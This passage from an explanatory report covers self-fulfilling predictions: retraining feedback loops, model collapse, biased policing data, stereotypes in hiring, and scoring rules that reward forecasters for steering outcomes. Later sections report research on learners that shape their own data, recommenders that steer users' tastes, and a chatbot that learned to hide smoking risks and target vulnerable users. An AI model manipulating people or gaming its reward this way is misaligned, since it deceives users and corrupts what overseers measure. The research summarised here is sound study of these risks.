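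Retraining fails in lending for a different reason. Hardt allows a model to change how often each kind of case appears, because this doesn't affect the average outcome within each kind. But every kind must continue to appear, and a lender's cutoff removes whole groups from the data, as in the example from Valdrighi and colleagues where every applicant would have repaid. Even a strong signal can't correct the model if nobody records it. Even with some data on every kind of case, a model too simple to fit each kind separately may carry errors from one to another.

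Hardt's equation assumes that a video's boost is proportional to its prediction, so two videos with nearly equal predictions get nearly equal boosts. The two-song market breaks this assumption because first place on the list brings the same advantage whether the lead is large or tiny, which is how the better song got stuck in second place. Rescaling the predicted scores would have made no difference, since the list depends only on their order. Hardt's ranking result therefore applies to a site that gives each item exposure in proportion to its score, but not to an ordinary ranked list.

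People may also change how they respond over time, so that *a* and *b* vary. According to Hardt, the initial error still fades as long as the feedback stays below a fixed limit. In *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, Banihashem, Collina and colleagues study a more complicated case, in which users strategically adapt to an AI system that retrains on their interactions without exploring. They find that even though the users and the system have the same goals, the process can go wrong in two ways, one of which is a failure to converge.

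#### Feedback that differs between cases

Hardt also works out what happens when the feedback strength varies from case to case. If *s* is the part of a case's outcome that doesn't depend on the model (the signal already multiplied by *a*), its prediction converges to

*s*/(1 − *b*),

provided that *b* lies between −1 and 1. Each case now has its own multiplier, so the final order can differ from the order of the signals.

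Suppose video A is by an unknown musician and gets most of its audience from the site's front page, while video B is by a famous band whose fans search for it. A has *s* = 2 minutes and *b* = 0.8, and B has *s* = 4 minutes and *b* = 0.5. The site starts by predicting 6 minutes for both.

| Retrainings | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
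| 3 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Limit | 10.0 | 8.0 |

B's signal is twice as strong as A's. When retraining starts from equal predictions, it correctly ranks B first for two rounds. A then overtakes B and stays ahead, because A's prediction settles at 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 and B's at 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8. This wrong order is the only stable one, so it would return even if the site reset its predictions.

When feedback is strong, small differences in its strength have large effects. The multiplier is 10 when *b* = 0.90 and 20 when *b* = 0.95. If two equally good videos had these values of *b*, one would end up with a prediction twice as high as the other's because it responds slightly more to promotion. This seriously limits how well retraining can find quality, since there is little reason to expect promotion to affect every item equally. In search results, for example, the effect of position varied with the type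 of query and the layout of the page.

A penalty can help here too. It changes the limit to *s*/(1 + δ − *b*), which makes the multipliers more alike. With δ = 0.5, A converges to 2/0.7, or about 2.9 minutes, and B to 4/1.0, or 4 minutes, which is the correct order. Any penalty above 0.1 is enough in this example. But to choose a penalty, the site would have to know roughly how much the feedback varies, which it could learn by estimating *b* from successive models. Rescaling is less dependable, because Hardt's result for it doesn't hold in general when the feedback differs between cases.

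### Models trained on their own text

A language model predicts the next word, or part of a word, from the text before it. People publish text generated by these models, companies collect it, and later models train on it. Hardt treats text from outside this loop as the stable signal and generated text as the feedback. If 10% of the training text in each round comes from outside the loop and the rest from the latest model, then *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9. The difference between the model's probabilities and those in real text shrinks by 10% each round, so again 35% of it remains after ten rounds.

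The two shares always add up to 1, so the limit is the distribution of real text, with no factor to correct. The error still disappears if the fresh share shrinks toward zero slowly enough. If the share is 1/2 in the first retraining, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, 1% of the initial error remains after 99 retrainings, and it continues to fall. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the error remains forever. In general, the error disappears only if the fresh shares add up to infinity.

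Companies usually keep their old data, which slows the correction. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so a constant supply of fresh text has less and less influence. If 10% of each batch is fresh text, a company that trained only on the latest batch would halve the initial error in seven rounds. If it keeps all its data and the pool is already large, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as it has already run.

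#### What limited data change

These results assume unlimited data in every round. If a company trained only on generated text, Hardt's model would stay exactly as it was. With a limited sample, it would lose some of what it had learned.

Suppose an expression appears in one in 1,000 real sentences. A model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 sentences to train the next one. The chance that none of them contains the expression is 37%. If none does, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it. Even if the expression survives the first round, chance will eventually eliminate it.

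If 100 of the 1,000 sentences are fresh, the expression can return. Its average frequency over many rounds is then correct, as the theory predicts, but individual models can still be worse at rare cases. The expression arrives in a fresh sentence only about once in ten rounds, and a model in this loop would lack it about two thirds of the time, compared with 37% for a model trained on 1,000 real sentences.

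Researchers call such deterioration model collapse, though they disagree about what counts. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several definitions, including any increase in error compared with training on real data alone, steadily worsening performance, the loss of rare cases, and the appearance of things that never occur in real data. A loop with 10% fresh text collapses by the strictest of these definitions even while it improves from round to round.

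The danger is greatest when developers discard the real data. *Collapse or Thrive* compared ways of using data in two statistical estimation problems and in fine-tuning language models. Replacing all the data with generated data in each round led to collapse in all three settings. When the researchers kept the real data and added generated data to it, the models remained stable, even as the share of real data approached zero. Keeping old data therefore protects against sampling losses, although it slows the correction in Hardt's idealized model.

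*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) considers limited samples and fresh data together. It repeatedly estimates the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution from a growing pool. Each new batch mixes real samples with samples from the latest estimate, and the estimation doesn't distinguish between them. For the estimates to converge to the truth, the fractions of the whole pool that are new real samples in each round must add up to infinity, which matches Hardt's condition for a growing pool. Any constant share of fresh data in the batches meets this condition.

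Convergence can still be extremely slow. If less than half of each batch is generated, the error falls at the same rate as with purely real data, but from a higher level. Above half, it falls more slowly. Halving the mean squared error then takes 32 times as much data if 90% of each batch is generated, and about a million billion times as much at 99%. In simulations that started with 20 real samples and added 10 samples a round, the squared error at 90% rose by 25% before it began to fall. With no fresh data at all, keeping the old data didn't correct the error, but the squared error of the mean never exceeded twice its initial value.

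Estimating a bell curve is much simpler than learning a language. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on a mixture of photographs and its own output. Its images became better than those of the first round whenever the new data included a constant share of real photographs, but never when the new data had no photographs. With a large share of generated images, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory doesn't predict. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that the cause might be a simple training method or a small model.

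Errors can build up during retraining from sources other than limited samples. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) identifies four sources of error, including finite data, in the type of model behind many image generators. One of them, the truncation of the mathematical process these models use, causes a progressive drift from the real data on its own. According to earlier work summarized in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data and the sample size, rather than on repeated training alone.

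Developers could remove generated text if they could detect it reliably, but reliable detection remains an open problem. Turgeman and Tirer calculate when removal would be worth the effort. While generated samples are a minority of each batch, the benefit of removing them stays limited however much data the developers collect. When generated samples make up 90% to 95% of a pool of a million, removing them would improve the estimate as much as having about 1,000 times as many real samples.

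## Why certainty grows while errors stay hidden

A model that trains mostly on its own output learns little from more of it. But the usual measures of certainty rise with the number of records, regardless of their source, and a feedback loop adds records every round.

### How an early accident hardens

In the urn model of policing, the officer is more likely to visit the area with more recorded crime. Suppose areas A and B have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball for each. After ten finds, the urn holds 12 balls, and it is more likely than not (a 55% chance) that at least nine of them belong to the same area, purely by chance.

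What happens next depends only on what the urn holds now. If it holds *N* balls and A's share of them is *p*, the long-run share of patrols in A will average *p*, with a standard deviation of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*N* + 1)).

With *p* = 0.75 and 12 balls, the standard deviation is 0.12. The final share has a 95% chance of falling between 48% and 94%, so later draws could still largely reverse the accident. With 1,000 balls and the same *p*, the standard deviation is 0.014 and the range is 72% to 78%. The urn is no closer to the correct share of 50%, but each new draw now changes its share much less.

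Suppose an analyst treats the 1,000 balls as independent reports of where crime happens. The textbook standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), which is also 0.014, so the analyst concludes that A has between 72% and 78% of the crime. This is an excellent forecast of what the department will record, but it is wrong by 18 standard errors as an estimate of crime.

The records have some value, but their meaning depends on where officers patrolled. Suppose 75% of patrols go to area A and 25% to area B, and 75 of the next 100 crimes found are in A. The analyst wants to know whether the two areas have equal crime or A has three times as much.

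| Expected share of finds in A | If crime is equal | If A has three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the patrols | 50% | 75% |
| Allowing for the patrols | 75% | 90% |

If the analyst ignores the patrols, the 75 finds are about 480,000 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first. Accounting for the patrols reverses the result, making the same finds about 10,000 times as likely under the first. More data would make the analyst more confident in whichever conclusion they had reached, including the wrong one.

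### No error signal

King and Mertens use the term "retrospective process mistake" for the analyst's error of treating results that earlier predictions influenced as independent reasons to trust new ones. They argue that people rarely notice this mistake because a prediction that comes true produces no error signal, meaning no mismatch between prediction and outcome that would prompt anyone to look for a fault.

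In a thought experiment, police captains receive daily forecasts of crime hot spots from the same data scientists, but a software bug has made the forecasts essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted hot spots and, after a month, sees more recorded crime there than in comparable places. Another rotates officers through the hot spots to share the hard work, but keeps the number in each place the same. This captain finds that the forecasts don't match the records and starts asking questions. A third sends officers away from the hot spots to reduce their stress, and also finds that the forecasts fail.

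Only the captain who distorted the records has no reason to complain. That captain will probably trust the next month's forecasts more, which can happen without any retraining. The forecasts' success also seems to justify the captain's original reason for believing them, whether that was good evidence, a vendor's reputation or a prejudice about the neighborhood.

King and Mertens think self-confirming predictions make it hard to hold anyone accountable. Usually nobody asks for an explanation, because nothing appears to have gone wrong. If someone does, the data scientists can say that they only forecast crime, and the police captain can say that the patrols only followed the forecasts. Both treat the crime figures as given, although together they helped produce them. Organizations make this worse when they separate the people who build a model from the people who use it. Conscientious checking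 can also make it worse, because a long list of correct predictions discourages people from checking further. King and Mertens see no quick fix, but they suggest that model builders and users coordinate more closely, with someone responsible for overseeing the whole process.

This explains why nobody is held responsible for such errors, but it does less to excuse them. King and Mertens themselves concede that the captain perhaps should have foreseen the effect of extra patrols. If a department knows that its patrols affect its records but doesn't keep count of the patrols, someone can be held responsible for that choice, even if every forecast came true.

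### Where another measurement would expose the error

The argument about error signals applies only to checks that compare a prediction with its recorded outcome. In many of the cases so far, a different measurement would have revealed the error.

| Case | What seems to confirm the prediction | What could expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Merton's bank | The bank fails | Its accounts from before the rumor |
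| Benefits inspections | More recorded fraud in group A | Fraud found per randomly chosen file |
| Patrols | More recorded crime in area A | Finds per visit, if officers notice crime equally well in both areas |
| Radiotherapy | Patients with fast-growing tumors die, and the AUC rises | Their survival compared with the original forecast |
| Song in second place | Fewer clicks | Clicks when the site shuffles the order |
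| Refused borrowers | The loans that the bank did make are profitable | Nothing, unless some of those borrowers get loans |
| Withdrawal of life support | The patient dies | Nothing for that patient; for the test, similar patients who stayed on support |

The bank's accounts already exist, and the inspectors and patrols need only a record of where they looked. The radiotherapy signal disappears once the hospital retrains the model on the new deaths. If every borrower or coma patient with a given prediction gets the same decision, no analysis of the organization's own results is enough.

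Errors in self-confirming predictions can therefore sometimes be detected, though the check that organizations most often run gives no error signal. King and Mertens note that a control group, for whom nobody acts on the predictions, could reveal the problem. They argue that people who need a prediction today often can't wait for such a study.

### Several forecasts that would all come true

In each of those cases the prediction was wrong about something, such as whether the bank was solvent before the rumor. But sometimes the only fact in question depends on what people expect, and then any of several incompatible forecasts can prove accurate if people believe it.

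The 1954 proofs that a public forecast can come true also help explain why several different forecasts can. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon were answering a worry about infinite regress. If a forecaster adjusts a forecast to allow for the public's reaction, the public reacts to the adjusted forecast, and that one turns out wrong too. Grunberg and Modigliani later described this worry in *Reflexive Prediction*.

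Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the published forecast and the vertical axis shows the resulting outcome, both from 0 to 100%. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A curve from the left edge to the right edge shows the public's response to each forecast. It must start on or above the diagonal, because no outcome is below 0%, and end on or below it, because none is above 100%. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

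The curve may also meet the diagonal more than once. A straight line can't, unless it runs along the diagonal, so Hardt's equation for retraining has a single stable prediction whenever the feedback strength *b* differs from 1. An S-shaped curve can meet the diagonal three times. Suppose people at a bank respond to forecasts of how many depositors will withdraw their money.

| Forecast | 5% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
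|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depositors who withdraw | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |

Forecasts of 5%, 50% and 95% would each come true if announced. The 50% forecast is unstable because the curve is steeper than the diagonal there (*b* is above 1). If the forecaster announces 60% by mistake, 75% withdraw, and a new forecast based on that result leads to still more withdrawals. Small errors around 5% or 95% shrink with each new forecast.

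Coming true is thus a weak test of a forecast. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) makes this point and proposes that a forecaster report a set of values instead of choosing one. The set shrinks to an ordinary estimate when the forecast has no influence on the outcome.

A curve with a jump may never meet the diagonal. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing only if the forecast chance of mass infection is above 50%, and distancing prevents mass infection, so any single forecast is wrong. The forecaster can avoid this by giving two forecasts: many infections without distancing and few with it. Both are correct whether or not policymakers impose distancing.

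Whether an accurate forecast exists can also depend on the data it uses. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Employers who expect little

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, worked out how several accurate beliefs could arise in a labor market. In their model, employers decide which workers get a demanding, better-paid job, and workers are qualified only if they have paid for training beforehand. Employers can't see who has trained, but they know each worker's group and the result of an imperfect test.

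In a version with invented numbers, the job is worth $10,000 to a worker. Workers' training costs are spread evenly from $0 to $10,000 in every group. An employer gains $5,000 by giving the job to a qualified worker and loses $20,000 by giving it to an unqualified one, so it should give the job only to workers with at least an 80% chance of being qualified. Qualified workers pass the test 40% of the time, unqualified workers fail it 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear.

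Suppose employers expect 80% of a group to be qualified. Of every 100 workers, they expect 48 qualified and 4 unqualified ones to get unclear results. They therefore expect 92% of workers with unclear results to be qualified, so they hire them. A worker who trains is then certain to get the job, while one who doesn't has a 20% chance. Training is worth $8,000, so the 80% of workers who can get it for less do so.

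Suppose employers expect only 40% of another group to be qualified. Of every 100 workers, they expect unclear results from 24 qualified workers and 12 unqualified ones. Only two thirds of the workers with unclear results would be qualified, which is too low a share for employers to hire them, so only workers who pass get the job. Training raises a worker's chance of getting the job from zero to 40%, which is worth $4,000, and 40% of the group train.

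| Per 100 workers | Employers expect 80% | Employers expect 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified workers | 80 | 40 |
| Workers who get the job | 84 | 16 |
| Employers' total gain | $320,000 | $80,000 |
| Workers' total gain, after training costs | $520,000 | $80,000 |

Employers are right about both groups, and an audit of qualifications would find no error. They would be wrong only if they concluded that the second group had less ability, since both groups face the same costs. Everyone, including the employers, does worse under the low expectation.

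A small chance difference can decide which belief takes hold. In this example, employers give the job to workers with unclear results if they expect at least 57% of the group to be qualified. If employers had first judged each group by a sample of 20 workers, a group with 12 qualified workers in its sample would end up 80% qualified, while a group with 11 would end up 40% qualified.

One employer acting alone can't correct this. Workers train before they know which employer they will meet, so a single employer's leniency doesn't affect whether they train. If that employer gave the job to everyone in the second group with an unclear result, it would gain $120,000 on the 24 qualified workers and lose $240,000 on the other 12. The loss would seem to justify the low expectation. Coate and Loury point out that if workers trained after joining a firm, an employer who understood the process could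 try different standards for promotion and learn from how workers responded.

Forcing employers to give both groups the job at the same rate may help, and Coate and Loury identify conditions under which it always eliminates the stereotype. But they also show that it can make the stereotype worse. Suppose the second group makes up 10% of workers in the example. Employers could meet the requirement by giving 84% of its members the job, including three quarters of those who fail the test. An untrained worker would then have an 80% chance of getting the job, so training would be worth $2,000 and only 20% of the group would train. Employers would again be right about how many in the group train, but the number would be lower than before.

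The model shows that differences between groups can arise this way, but not how many real differences did. It also leaves out competition between employers with different beliefs, which Coate and Loury acknowledge might weaken a stereotype over time.

### A forecast that passes its tests

The arguments from 1954 proved that an accurate forecast exists when the response has no jumps, but they didn't show how to find one efficiently. Perdomo gives an efficient method that works even with jumps. The forecaster uses a procedure that stays calibrated over time even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. After many rounds, the forecaster keeps every rule the procedure produced and picks one at random for each new case. Forecasts then match outcomes on average, both overall and within each group in a chosen collection. Halving the remaining mismatch takes roughly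 four times as much data.

Perdomo shows with a simple example that such forecasts can still be very poor. An event's true chance is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower if it is above 50%. No fixed forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and just above 50% is right on average. That forecaster's mean squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. A forecast of 0% or 100% has an error of only 0.01, because it is wrong 1% of the time.

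Perdomo calls accurate forecasts undesirable when they match the outcomes on average but explain none of the variation in them. These forecasts are also stable, and Perdomo observes that someone looking at the data they produce might think the forecasts had no influence and were simply very good.

If the event in the example were a student dropping out of school, forecasts of 0% and 100% would have the same squared error, even though 1% of students would drop out under the first and 99% under the second. A measure of accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer the forecast of 0%.

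### When the sample agrees and the population doesn't

Perdomo's guarantee applies when the people who supply the data react as everyone else will. Organizations often test a model on a small group first, and a successful test can be misleading. For example, a country road would stay clear if a navigation app recommended it to 50 drivers in a test, but it would jam if the app recommended it to everyone leaving a concert.

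Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, studied how far a model's error on its training sample can differ from its error on the whole population when both may react to its predictions. In the worst case they derive, the sample fulfills the predictions while the population does the opposite. They call the result an "empirical echo chamber". The model fits its training data well because those people behaved as it predicted, and retraining on them moves it further from a model that would fit everyone else.

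Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the size of the problem with German employment records. Job centers give training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment, and the training may help them find work, which changes the data. In a sample of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, at least one recorded characteristic changed for 1,816 within 14 days. The researchers treated these changes as reactions to a model and calculated with 95% confidence that the model's error in the population would exceed its error in the sample by no more than 0.30. That is a wide margin, since a model that gave everyone a 50% risk would have an error of 0.69 on the same scale.

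Only 0.01 of that margin comes from the limited sample size. The other 0.29 comes from the 3% of people whose data changed. An ordinary margin of error shrinks as data accumulate, but a much larger sample would barely narrow this one if the same share of people reacted. In a simulation that assigned job training to between 1% and 50% of people and assumed that it always worked, the margin grew as more people received training. The job center therefore became less certain that its model would work elsewhere as it helped more people.

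These figures are upper limits and may be far above the real difference. The records also contained no predictions, so we can't tell from them whether any German job center has been misled in this way. For an organization that doesn't know how people will react, Rodemann and colleagues recommend using the model trained before anyone reacted, because it has the strongest guarantee for new people, and using the later samples to estimate how many of those people its predictions will change.

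## Predictors rewarded for making their predictions come true

Training can reward a predictor for how accurate its predictions are after people have reacted to them. A prediction that is easy to fulfill can then score higher than one that states the predictor's actual estimate. This differs from a job center retraining its model on the latest outcomes, which doesn't reward the model for having influenced them.

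### When exaggeration pays

Suppose a crowdfunding site publishes the chance that each project will reach its funding goal. Backers prefer projects that look likely to succeed, so each percentage point added to a forecast raises the true chance by 0.8 points (a feedback strength *b* of 0.8). For one kind of project, the stable forecast is 60%, meaning that if the site announces 60%, then 60% of these projects succeed.

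The site rewards its forecaster, a person or a program, for a low Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails.

| Forecast | True chance after the forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 0.12 |
| 30% | 36% | 0.23 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 76% | 0.18 |
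| 100% | 92% | 0.08 |

The stable forecast has the worst score in the table, whereas in the earlier coin example it scored slightly worse than the best one. The expected error is the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance, plus the true chance times one minus that chance, which measures how unpredictable the event is. At 60%, the gap is zero but the event is hard to predict, so the expected error is 0.24. A forecast of 100% has a small gap, which adds less than 0.01, and makes success so likely that the second part falls to 0.07.

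A slightly weaker kind of project has a stable forecast of 45%. The forecaster gets the best score by announcing 0%, after which only 9% of these projects succeed. The stable forecasts for the two kinds of project differ by 15 points, but their success rates end up differing by 83 points, even though the forecaster gains nothing from any project's success or failure.

Ordinary retraining wouldn't do this, because with *b* below 1 it returns to the stable forecast from any starting point.

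With weaker feedback, the forecast that gets the best Brier score is less extreme. If the stable forecast is 60%, the best-scoring forecast is 63% when *b* is 0.2 and 80% when *b* is 0.4. When *b* is above 0.5, the best score always comes from announcing 0% or 100%.

### Why standard scoring rules fail

A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score and the logarithmic score used to train language models are both proper. But this guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event.

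Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) drop that assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They prove that under every strictly proper rule, the best-scoring forecast is not stable in some situations, even when the feedback is weak enough that only one stable forecast exists. They also show that if the public's response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the chance that the best-scoring forecast is stable is zero, leaving aside forecasts that rule out some outcome entirely.

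A small exaggeration brings only a very small penalty, because the penalty grows with the square of the gap. The benefit of a more predictable event grows roughly in proportion to the exaggeration, so near a stable forecast it is usually larger than the penalty.

Weak influence limits the damage. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting true chance is at most the feedback strength *b* times the forecast's distance from 50%. A feedback strength of 0.1 allows a gap of up to 5 percentage points, and 0.4 allows up to 20. In simulations, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the largest gap matched this limit for *b* up to 0.5, then shrank because the event increasingly followed the forecast. At *b* = 0.9 it was back to 5 points, so a small gap can mean that a forecaster has either very little influence or a great deal.

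For yes-or-no events, a different scoring rule can make the gap as small as desired if the influence has a known limit, but it has to penalize the same error very unequally at different probabilities. To keep the gap within one point when *b* is 0.8, the exponential type of rule used in the proof would penalize a small error near 67% about 600,000 times as heavily as one near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy at one probability and a few cents at another, and prove that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar problem.

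With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. In 948 random simulated situations with five outcomes, the average gap under the Brier score was equivalent to overstating one outcome's probability by 7 points and understating another's by the same amount. The simulations used simple linear models, so they indicate that large errors are possible but don't measure how common they are in practice.

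### Training methods that exploit the effect

A high score for manipulation matters only if a learner can discover how to manipulate during training. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it didn't exist, even with enough capacity and experience to exploit it. They built two small tests in which a learner could improve its later results by changing its own data.

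In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so predicting zero for each gives the lowest expected squared error in the current step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next step. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but if the other number has a variance of 1, it reduces the next step's error by 1.

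The second is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the learner's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. Krueger and colleagues rewarded the learner only for the current round, so it was supposed to defect.

Learners given standard training almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, learners often failed the tests, especially when replacements were frequent. A learner that had accepted worse results early on to get easier data did better later, so the selection step copied it, although nobody had changed the measure of performance.

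Even without selection among a population, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner usually repeated its previous move, so it mostly compared the reward for cooperating after cooperating (0) with the reward for defecting after defecting (−0.5). Cooperation therefore looked at least as good as defection, even though it always lowered the current round's reward by half a point.

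As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited the next one. This nearly eliminated the behavior in both tests, except in some cases with small populations and very frequent selection. The remedy did not work well in a third experiment, a simulated news site where articles changed readers' interests and affected which readers stayed. There, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training. It also changed the readers more once accuracy exceeded 60%, though it changed them less below that level.

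### Recommenders that make users easier to please

A recommender trained for long-term engagement has a similar incentive, because its reward is higher if users develop tastes that are easy to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues compared such a system with one trained only for immediate engagement, using simulated users, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). The users' preferences drifted toward whatever they expected to find rewarding, and some preferences made their choices more predictable.

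The researchers scored the items users chose in three ways: by users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Preferences used to score the items | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term engagement with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
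| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term system achieved the most engagement by steering users toward one small range of preferences. By users' original tastes, the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The system in the last column was also rewarded for items that suited the other two sets of preferences, which reduced engagement by 30%. It scored better in the last two rows partly because it was trained on those measures.

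Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which the long-term system would act on its incentive, so their experiment shows how manipulation could arise, but not how often real recommenders manipulate people. It also suggests a way to look for manipulation before deployment. A model trained only on past recommendations and choices predicted the simulated users' preference changes well enough to rank the penalized system above the unpenalized one. With real users, however, nobody could check such predictions against the users' true preferences.

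### Scoring only the forecasts nobody saw

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes removing the incentive by changing which forecasts earn a reward. In a small, random share of cases, the system's forecast stays hidden and an automatic process later scores it against what happened. In all other cases people see the forecast, but the system gets no reward. Influencing people can't improve its score, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

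The main drawback is that such a forecast can be wrong once people do see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6, the network learned to predict 6, and publication raised the profit to 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were hidden but stayed high when they were published.

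The method also produces data slowly. If 1% of answers stay hidden, the system needs about 50,000 questions to get 500 scored answers. The hidden cases must also include a real test of whatever the question asks. For example, if the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to try the treatment even though nobody has seen the prediction. When an answer is hidden, no one may ask a second system the same question, because that system's answer could influence the outcome.

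For warnings, people may need a forecast of what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants predictions that lead people to prevent the predicted harm. It describes a variant that hides answers only inside the model the system uses for planning. People still receive the real answers, but the forecasts then depend on how well that model represents a world without those answers.

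Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each action people might take, as in the social distancing example, but the forecaster can then influence which action they choose. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) discusses an example that fits a company choosing between two projects, one with a 50% chance of success and one with 25%. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the company chooses the first project, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If the forecaster falsely gives the first project a 20% chance, the company chooses the second, and the expected score improves to −0.56 because the second project's outcome is easier to predict. The company doesn't find out that the forecast for the first project was false because it never tries that project.

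Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and subtracting the others' average score from each one's own. Steering the company toward a predictable project then raises every score equally, so no forecaster gains by it. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In a toy experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained this way stayed honest. Models trained without competition became more accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all the actions improved at first and then declined. Hudson had built the predictions' effect on the decision into their training, so the experiment is a better test of the remedy than of how likely the problem is.

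### Evidence from language models, people and traders

The simplest way to avoid the incentive is to train a model on events that are already over, since it can't earn a reward by changing their outcomes. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained language models on 100,000 past questions, 90,000 of them synthetic, and reached a Brier score of 0.19 on newer ones. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) used resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events.

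It is less clear what a model trained only on past data would do once people act on its forecasts. Hudson warns that it might still learn to aim for a high score by any means, including by influencing outcomes. The protection from training only on past data also ends if developers continue training the model on outcomes that its forecasts affected, as with the agents described in *When Prediction Shapes the Future*, which forecast, act and retrain on their own records.

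The closest experiment with language models involves advice rather than forecasts. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot to get approval from simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who did had a good experience and rated the chatbot higher later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. In another setting, where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to recognize those users and behaved normally with everyone else. Safety training and filtering out bad conversations helped only in some settings, and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

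Williams and colleagues call the smoking scenario unrealistic, and their chatbot was rewarded for its ratings rather than its accuracy. Nobody has yet shown that a deployed predictor learned to choose forecasts because they would come true. The evidence that training can produce this behavior comes from simulations.

Some evidence suggests that people would respond to such forecasts. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, told participants that an AI had predicted whether they would take two boxes or only the second. The first box always held $1, and the second held $3 if the AI had predicted that they would take it alone and nothing otherwise. In one of the studies, 201 people played five rounds, and the supposed AI gave each person the same prediction every time. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%.

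The improvement came from the group for whom the AI always predicted "both boxes", 69% of whom took both by the last round. They may just have noticed that the second box was always empty, so this isn't strong evidence that they trusted the AI. But a training process that compared the two fixed predictions by their accuracy in the last round would have selected "both boxes", partly because that prediction had changed what people did.

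Human traders have acted on this kind of incentive in a real market. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied Polymarket bets on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise over five minutes. After these bets launched in February 2026, net trading on the largest Bitcoin exchange rose by about 50% in the ten seconds before each bet closed. Part of the resulting price change then reversed, which suggests traders were moving the price to win their bets. When an unusually large burst of trading went against a side with at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods.

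A sudden price change could overturn a bet whether or not anyone caused it deliberately, so a later rule change provides better evidence of manipulation. In August, Polymarket began settling the bets on an average price, soon calculated over the last 60 seconds, which made a late push much less effective. The bursts largely disappeared. The 921 accounts that the researchers had identified as likely manipulators made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Some decline was likely anyway because the researchers had picked those accounts for their earlier profits, but a drop this large was unlikely.

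## Detecting and interrupting the loop in a running system

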